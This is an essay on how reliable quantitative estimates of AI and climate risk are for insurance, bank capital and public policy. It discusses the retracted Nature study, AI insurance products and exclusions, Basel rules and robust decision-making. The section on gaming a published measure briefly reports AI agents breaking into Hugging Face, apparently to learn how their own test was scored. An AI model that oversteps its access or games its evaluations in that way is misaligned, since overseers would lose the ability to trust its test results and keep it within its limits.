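In August 2025 Nature published two critiques. One of them, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025), dealt with faulty economic data for a single country, Uzbekistan, from 1995 to 1999. Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*, report that leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss of world output in 2100 from 62% to 23%.

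The other criticism was that neighbouring regions share weather and trade, so 1,600 regions provide much less evidence than 1,600 unconnected ones would. An analyst who ignores these connections will report a range that is too narrow.

Kotz and his coauthors broadly agreed with the criticisms and published a revised analysis the same month. They corrected the Uzbek data instead of dropping the country, and accounted for the connections between regions. Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative blog, quotes Nature's retraction notice on these changes.

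| Result for the middle of the century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Range of economic damage | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Probability that damage differs between high and low emissions by 2050 | 99% | 90% |

Nature decided that the changes were too large for a correction. The authors retracted the study in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). In a statement to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, PIK (2025) maintained that climate change does substantial economic damage that outweighs the cost of ambitious action.

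The revised range overlaps almost completely with the original, so a bank that had used the whole range for 2050 would not need to change its plans much. If the critics' version is right, a bank that had used the single figure for 2100 would have overstated the loss by a factor of 2.7. The two comparisons use different corrections as well as different dates, so we can't conclude from them that the error grew with time. But small errors in a growth rate compound, which is a good reason to check distant figures more carefully.

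The researchers would have found the problem before publication if they had repeated the calculation, leaving out one country at a time, and looked for large changes in the result. Peer reviewers and the NGFS could have asked for this test. Analysts can also use it on AI scenarios by leaving out one expert, benchmark or past incident at a time and recalculating the figure. If the figure depends mainly on one of them, they should investigate that one before anyone sets a capital requirement.

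### Interest rates as a check on AI expectations

No market sells direct insurance against AI transforming the economy or causing human extinction, but interest rates may contain some information about both. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that either prospect should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or doubt they will be alive, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract funds.

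When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They thought either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. Anyone sure of the second explanation could try to profit by betting that rates would rise.

The check is a better test of the belief that transformative AI is certain than of the belief that it is possible. The Ramsey formula shows why. Suppose investors believe AI will either raise consumption growth to 10% a year for 30 years or leave it at 2%. With δ at 1% and η at 2, as in the earlier examples, the 30-year real rate would be as follows.

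| Chance of 10% growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 21% |

In the formula, a 20% chance of an enormous boom raises the interest rate by only 0.7 percentage points. An extra dollar would be worth so little to people in the boom that the slow-growth case almost entirely determines how much people save today. The formula also gives a rate of 5% when there is no chance of a boom, well above the real rates that long-term lenders have actually received. An error that large could easily hide the 0.7-point effect of a 20% chance of a boom.

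Extinction risk has an even smaller effect on interest rates. A constant yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by about the same number of percentage points. The AI experts in the persuasion tournament put the risk at 3% by 2100, which would add about 0.04 percentage points, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005. Nobody could detect either increase in bond prices, so we can't use low interest rates to tell which group is right.

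Even a clear rise in interest rates would not show whether investors expect good or bad outcomes from AI, because either expectation would raise rates. Government borrowing and inflation risk also affect long-term rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought new goods that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that extend life, people might save more to afford them, and rates might not rise.

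Event studies try to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by measuring how yields move just after AI news. Long-term US yields fell on average around the major model releases of 2023 and 2024. Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies that investors had become less confident of an AI boom, less worried about extinction, or both. But prices respond only to surprises, so yields could fall after an impressive release if investors had expected a better one. There were also few major releases, and other economic news may explain some of the movement.

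For an insurer, the price of a catastrophe bond that paid out after a major AI failure would be a more useful check than interest rates, because the bond would be tied to a specific loss. The insurer could work backwards from the price to a probability, as Chernick and colleagues did with nuclear premiums, but it would first have to estimate how much of the price reflected what investors charge for risk and ambiguity.

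## Whether the figures are good enough to act on

Few of these checks can show that a figure is accurate. Whether it is accurate enough depends on what someone wants to do with it.

| Use | What has to be right | Would a figure that is ten times too high still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | The event could happen, and each step could lead to the next | Yes |
| Ranking firms or risks | The order | Yes, if all the figures are ten times too high |
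| Setting a price | The average across all customers | Rarely |
| Setting capital or policy | The level, including very rare losses | Only if the lower figure would lead to the same decision |

A company that rehearses a three-day outage at its model provider may find that none of its staff can pay invoices by hand. This is useful to know whether the outage has a 1-in-10 or a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The Bank of England's private markets exercise and the live insurance test, DyGIST, mainly test for weaknesses of this kind. Insurance Journal describes the shock in the private markets exercise as "severe but plausible", which is enough for this purpose.

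The larger the risk load in a price, the less accurate the loss estimate has to be. If the van insurer charges $220 for cover with an expected loss of $200, claims 10% above its estimate wipe out its margin. The insurer of 1,000 firms that share an AI supplier charges nine times the expected loss. If the true probabilities are three times its estimates, its owners still earn 7.5% a year on their capital instead of 10%, and they lose money on average only if the true probabilities are more than nine times the estimates. But customers pay for this safety margin, and a rival with a lower estimate can take the business.

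Capital and policy decisions have no such margin, and their errors don't average out across thousands of customers. In the same example, overlooking a 1-in-1,000 event cut the insurer's capital from $600 million to $100 million.

### Telling careful firms from careless ones

Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers can price coverage for individual AI companies well. Their paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), draws on the history of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers usually assess a customer with a long questionnaire. The answers may show that a company encrypts its data, but not whether it has set up the encryption properly. An insurer that asks for a closer inspection risks losing the customer to a competitor that doesn't. Most insurers therefore base premiums on revenue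 and industry, and a company that improves its security pays about the same as before.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder still. Few insurers employ people who can audit an AI system, and specialists don't agree on which safeguards work. Insurers may not be able to find out from claims files, because the lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes keep details of failed safeguards out of the record in case the company is sued. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may be frequent enough to study.

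In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that every new risk lacks loss data and that testers can attack a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. He adds that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on questionnaires. He also argues that a price can be useful even if it doesn't distinguish between careful and careless customers, because companies will do less of whatever is risky if their premiums rise with how much they use AI.

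Suppose two firms each earn $80,000 a year from an AI agent. The careful firm's agent causes an average of $50,000 of harm to other people, and the careless firm's agent causes $150,000. The careless firm could reduce its average to $50,000 by spending $20,000 on safeguards. Neither firm pays for any harm unless it has to buy insurance.

| Premium | Careful firm | Careless firm | Combined profit minus harm |
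|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs its agent | Runs its agent | −$40,000 |
| $100,000 for both | Stops | Stops | $0 |
| Equal to each firm's expected harm | Runs its agent | Adds safeguards and runs its agent | $40,000 |

The crude premium achieves half of the possible improvement. Trout is right that it can restrain harmful activity, but it also stops an agent that does more good than harm. Schwarcz and Wolff are right that it gives the careless firm no reason to add safeguards, because the firm would pay $100,000 with or without them.

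The crude premium also has to be about right in total. If it were $10,000, both firms would keep running their agents as before. Trout acknowledges in his 2025 study that competing insurers might underprice a new risk to win customers and collect data. He also cites a suggestion that underwriters may underprice losses that take years to appear, because their successors will have to handle the claims. The case for crude pricing is therefore stronger for common AI errors, where claims soon reveal a premium that is too low, than for catastrophes.

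Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more optimistic about insurance and give the example of commercial property. As premiums rose, owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. But an insurer can inspect a roof and has years of claims to show how much a new one helps. Tomei and colleagues accept that AI risks are harder to assess because AI systems are opaque and share components.

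### What insurers do about AI in 2026

Insurers are selling cover for some AI risks while removing others from their older policies.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Affirmative cover, which names AI losses and pays for them | AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched cover for small businesses in March. |
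| Exclusions, which name AI losses and refuse to pay | Verisk's optional wording for general liability took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, filed a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability. |
| Silent exposure, where a policy doesn't mention AI and may have to pay | Many cyber, crime and professional liability policies |

Some losses fall into more than one of these groups. If a criminal uses a fake video of an executive to trick an employee into sending money, a specialist policy may pay for the response to the fraud. Whether the company recovers the money may depend on how its crime policy defines a direct instruction.

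Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with the 26 products, add-ons and exclusions in their review, which gives 1,430 combinations. Insurers had taken a public position, or left their position unclear, on 461 of them. Of these, 53% were affirmative, 27% were silent and 20% were exclusions. The 53% isn't the share of all AI risk that insurers cover, because 14 of the 26 items are affirmative AI products, which almost guarantees a large affirmative share. Leung and colleagues also relied on marketing material when they couldn't see contracts, and they describe their affirmative count as an upper bound.

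AI exclusions are spreading. CSIS cites a report from April 2026 that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. The approval rate doesn't show how many policies now exclude them.

### Whether withdrawal means the risk can't be priced

An insurer might exclude AI because it can't estimate the losses, because customers won't pay the price it needs, or because it wants to sell the cover separately. In the example of 1,000 firms, each would have to pay $67,000 for protection against an average loss of $7,400. If none would pay more than $30,000, the insurer would sell nothing, even if it knew every probability exactly.

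The evidence suggests that insurers can price the risk of chatbots inventing answers. Leung and colleagues found eight products that claim to cover it. Other insurers exclude it, which Leung and colleagues call a "market structure choice". Some insurers are clearly willing to try pricing the risk, though the prices they quote might still prove wrong.

No product in the review covers the losses that would build up across many customers if a shared model provider failed. Leung and colleagues think the probability of such a failure can be partly assessed from providers' records of past outages. They attribute the lack of cover mainly to losses arriving at the same time, which would push the premium above what customers would pay. That explanation is good for outages but weaker for a corrupted model, because outage records give little evidence of how often a model might be corrupted.

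Insurers' response to a higher limit can help show whether they lack knowledge or capital. After talking to insurers, Trout expected in 2025 that a few would cover catastrophes at leading AI developers up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expected the market to fail much above $500 million. Doubling a limit from $300 million to $600 million doesn't make the probability of an accident harder to estimate, so a refusal at the higher limit suggests that insurers lack capital or don't want to risk it on one customer.

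The price suggests that insurers also doubt their estimates. Per dollar of cover, it is 18 to 30 times the lowest price a pool of US nuclear insurers charged in 1981. Without a breakdown, an outsider can't tell how much of the difference reflects a higher expected loss and how much is an ambiguity charge.

Insurers that withdraw from a market can return. Trout notes that private insurers offered no cover for nuclear plants in the industry's early days, and little affordable terrorism cover after September 2001. Governments intervened in both cases, and insurers then worked on modelling the risks. They returned before they had much loss data, which suggests that fear of the largest losses had kept them away as much as the lack of data had.

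Insurers' withdrawal also affects how companies use AI. CSIS describes US insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because many businesses can't go ahead with activities they can't insure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* draws a more hopeful lesson from the 2010s, when insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) and other safeguards standard. That worked because a company could get cover by adopting the safeguards, whereas an absolute AI exclusion applies however safe a company becomes.

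### Do different measures rank firms in the same order?

An insurer or supervisor that doesn't trust the dollar figures might still use them to decide which firms to examine first. Climate risk is a good test of this, because several providers have scored the same companies. A correlation of 1 between two providers' scores means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one is no help in predicting the other.

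The results for physical risk, such as damage from floods and storms, are discouraging. *Let's Get Physical* (Hain, Kölbel and Leippold, 2022) compared six physical risk scores for companies, four from commercial providers and two from academics. The scores differed substantially, even when their methods were similar. *Please get your act together*, an investment newsletter's post about the research, reports that the correlation between scores was close to zero even for whole industries. An investor who sold the riskiest tenth of companies by one score would still hold about 90% of the riskiest tenth by another.

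Metrics of transition risk, the risk of losing money as the economy moves away from fossil fuels, agree more closely. *Climate Transition Risk Metrics* (2021) covers 69 metrics from nine providers for the 1,500 companies in the MSCI World share index. Bingler, Colesanti Senni and Monnin (2021), in *Uncertainty Is Not an Excuse*, report that such metrics vary widely but tend to agree on which companies are most exposed and, to a lesser extent, which are least exposed.

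The example below uses illustrative figures to show how two assessors can agree on the top and bottom of a ranking and still disagree about almost everything else.

| Firm | Expected yearly loss, assessor 1 | Rank | Expected yearly loss, assessor 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400,000 | 1 | $40,000 | 1 |
| B | $60,000 | 2 | $5,000 | 4 |
| C | $50,000 | 3 | $8,000 | 2 |
| D | $40,000 | 4 | $6,000 | 3 |
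| E | $5,000 | 5 | $1,000 | 5 |
| Total | $555,000 | | $60,000 | |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.7. A supervisor could confidently inspect firm A first, but would have no good basis for choosing between B, C and D. An insurer couldn't use these figures to set prices, because one assessor's total is nine times the other's.

Bingler and colleagues conclude that central banks can and should use the available metrics in supervision and monetary policy. That conclusion is reasonable for choosing which companies to examine, but weaker for deciding how much capital a bank should hold against its loans to them, because that decision requires an estimate of the level of risk.

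Agreement can also come from shared data. Every provider can see that a coal company has high emissions, so they may agree about it without knowing how much it would lose. Fliegel (2024) proposes a better test, which compares how strongly each metric responds to unexpected transition shocks. An insurer could run a similar test for AI without waiting for a catastrophe. It could rank its customers by how much they depend on a model provider, then check after the next ordinary outage whether the highest-ranked customers lost the most.

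### Why the Basel Committee ended banks' own models

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, faced the problem of levels when it decided how much capital banks need for operational risk. From 2004, its rules let banks calculate this figure themselves if their supervisor approved. A bank had to estimate the yearly loss it would exceed only once in 1,000 years, using its own losses, losses at other banks, scenarios and an assessment of its internal controls.

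No bank had close to 1,000 years of data, so a bank's scenarios and choice of distribution could largely determine its result. Dutta and Babbel's tests of five distributions showed how much freedom this gave banks.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed ending the use of internal models for this purpose, and confirmed the decision in December 2017. It said the approach was too complex and that banks' methods varied too much for anyone to compare the results, which had weakened confidence in banks' capital ratios. Two banks with identical risks could report different capital needs because their analysts made different modelling choices.

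The replacement is a formula:

**Capital = size component × loss multiplier**

The size component is 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure of the bank's income, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an income measure of €5 billion, the size component is €720 million. The multiplier depends on the bank's average losses over ten years.

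| Average operational losses per year | Loss multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| €30 million | 0.88 | €632 million |
| €48 million | 1.00 | €720 million |
| €100 million | 1.26 | €906 million |

The formula's results are easy to compare, but if the bank discovered a scenario in which a faulty AI agent cost it €2 billion, its capital requirement wouldn't change. National supervisors can also fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK have done, so that past losses don't affect the requirement either.

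The Basel Committee rejected the use of scenarios to calculate banks' capital for operational risk. Banks still use them to find weaknesses, and supervisors can demand extra capital from a bank that handles its risks badly. Insurance supervisors in the EU and the UK still let insurers calculate capital with approved internal models. Such models are easier to defend for storms, where modellers can use physics and long weather records, than for failures of AI systems. Scenarios for AI failures have more in common with the operational risk scenarios that the Committee stopped trusting.

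### Gaming a published measure

A bank that calculates its own capital requirement has a reason to choose assumptions that produce a low one. Matthew Plosser and João Santos tested for this in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), using loans that several banks had made together. Because the banks shared a borrower, their estimates of its risk should have been similar, but banks with less capital tended to report lower risk.

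An AI developer can improve its score on a safety test without making its system safer. Suppose an insurer charges $200,000 and offers a 25% discount to customers whose agents pass a published test. A customer could spend $120,000 on real improvements, or $10,000 on training its agent to recognise the test tasks. Either earns the $50,000 discount, so the customer has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper one. The insurer then collects $50,000 less for the same risk. Once most customers do this, the test no longer separates safe agents from dangerous ones.

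The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to learn how their own test was scored. A test result can therefore be misleading even if the developer didn't intend to cheat.

Companies can also reduce what they owe without reducing harm. Trout's example is a company that destroys records of its negligence. Lawyers provided by cyber insurers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, which lowers the risk of a lawsuit but makes it harder for the customer to fix the fault. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to ask AI companies for symbolic safeguards that would look good in court. An analyst who measures risk by liability payments would wrongly count all of these as improvements.

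The insurer in the example could keep its test tasks secret, change them often, and inspect some customers at random. Cheating saves a customer $40,000, so if the insurer inspects one customer in ten and always detects cheating when it inspects, the penalty must exceed $400,000 to remove the incentive. But if the tasks are secret, outside researchers can't check the test for mistakes. The insurer could reduce this problem by publishing its method and old tasks while keeping the current ones private.

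Firms have much less reason to manipulate a score that nobody uses to set prices or capital. A measure that ranks firms well in a research paper may therefore stop working soon after insurers or supervisors adopt it.

### AI risk probabilities and public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. There are no similar past events to count, they say, and no theory from which to calculate the risk. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers can use thousands of small impacts and the physics of collisions to estimate the frequency of large ones. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore depend on personal judgment, and in the persuasion tournament even the middle half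 of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government that limits what people can do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. This objection applies to public policy rather than private decisions, since an insurer that sells cover on a hunch mainly risks its owners' money. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that forecasts may be useful to companies.

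Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They compare one forecaster who always gives the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores higher under the logarithmic rule, which penalises forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened.

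That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores differently. About 100,000 questions would be enough if they answered the same ones, and about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. So a test could detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks, at least for risks near 1%. But detecting one who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that, and a good record on rare storms or bankruptcies might not carry over to AI.

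A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that uncertainty also weakens their own argument. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who predicted AI progress well. That helps with short-term questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects.

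A government can't avoid the question entirely, because doing nothing is also a decision. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. It is worth adopting if that chance is above

**$1 billion / (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.2%**

If credible estimates run from 1% to 10%, the government can act without knowing which is right, but a range of 0.001% to 5% can't settle whether it should. A rule that cost $10 million a year, perhaps one requiring companies to report incidents, would be worthwhile if the chance were as low as 0.002%, provided it reduced the risk as much. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive restrictions that only a high estimate could justify.

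### Numbers that look too precise

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck criticised the models behind climate policy for similar reasons, calling them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". The models estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Pindyck pointed out that Nordhaus's work implied a cost of about $20 or less, while a British government review led by Nicholas Stern implied more than $200, largely because Nordhaus and Stern chose different inputs. He also objected that modellers had little evidence for the formulas linking temperature to economic damage, that the models could not estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and that their detailed results gave a false impression of knowledge.

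Defenders of these models reply that an explicit model, unlike officials' instincts, lets readers see which assumptions cause a disagreement. For example, anyone can put Stern's discount rate into Nordhaus's model and see how much of the gap between their estimates disappears.

Pindyck also kept using numbers. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked experts how likely extreme outcomes were, such as a fall of 20% or more in GDP, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. Their answers implied a cost of $200 or more per tonne, or $80 to $100 when he removed outliers and focused on the most confident experts. Because his method relies on scenarios and expert elicitation, the results are judgments rather than measurements.

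His criticism applies to some AI valuations. Xu and colleagues put the expected loss from one coding session at $6,453, although their own definitions imply about $3,800. "A few thousand dollars" would have better described what they knew, and would be precise enough to decide whether a person should check the session, but not to set its insurance premium.

### Choosing without assigning probabilities

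Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Robust decision-making is a method for finding such policies. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, a US research organisation, described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). RAND researchers later used it to help a water agency in southern California plan for climate change.

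The analyst starts with the available options rather than a forecast, and uses a computer to test each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. For each future, the analyst calculates an option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option. The analyst seeks an option with low regret in as many futures as possible, then looks for the conditions in which that option fails, changes it to deal with them and repeats the test.

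Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers and wants to prepare for a failure over the next five years. A short outage would cost it $10 million and a long one $60 million. A backup model would prevent 80% of the loss, as long as it kept working. The table shows the total cost, in millions of dollars, of each option in four futures. All the figures are illustrative.

| Option | No failure | Short outage at the provider | Long outage at the provider | Long outage at the provider's cloud company | Largest regret |
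|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Backup model on the same cloud | 3 | 5 | 15 | 63 | 46 |
| Backup model on another cloud | 5 | 7 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Stop using agents | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The backup on the same cloud looks best until the analyst tests a failure of the cloud company, which would take down both models. The analyst then has reason to prefer the third option, which costs $2 million more and is never more than $5 million worse than the best choice. The company can reach this conclusion without estimating any probabilities.

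However, the company may be paying for protection it doesn't need. Ignoring short outages, the backup on another cloud costs less on average than doing nothing only if the chance of a long outage over the five years is above about 10%. If the chance is 1%, the backup costs $5.1 million on average and doing nothing costs $0.6 million.

The result also depends on which futures are included. If someone added a future in which a faulty agent cost $1 billion even with a backup, stopping the use of agents would have the lowest regret. Analysts who leave that future out are treating its probability as zero, but if they include it, it determines the result however unlikely it is. They can reduce this problem by asking a simpler question about probability at the end. The company's experts may be unable to say whether the chance of a long outage is 2% or 4% but still all agree that it is below 10%,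 which would be enough to reject the backup on cost.
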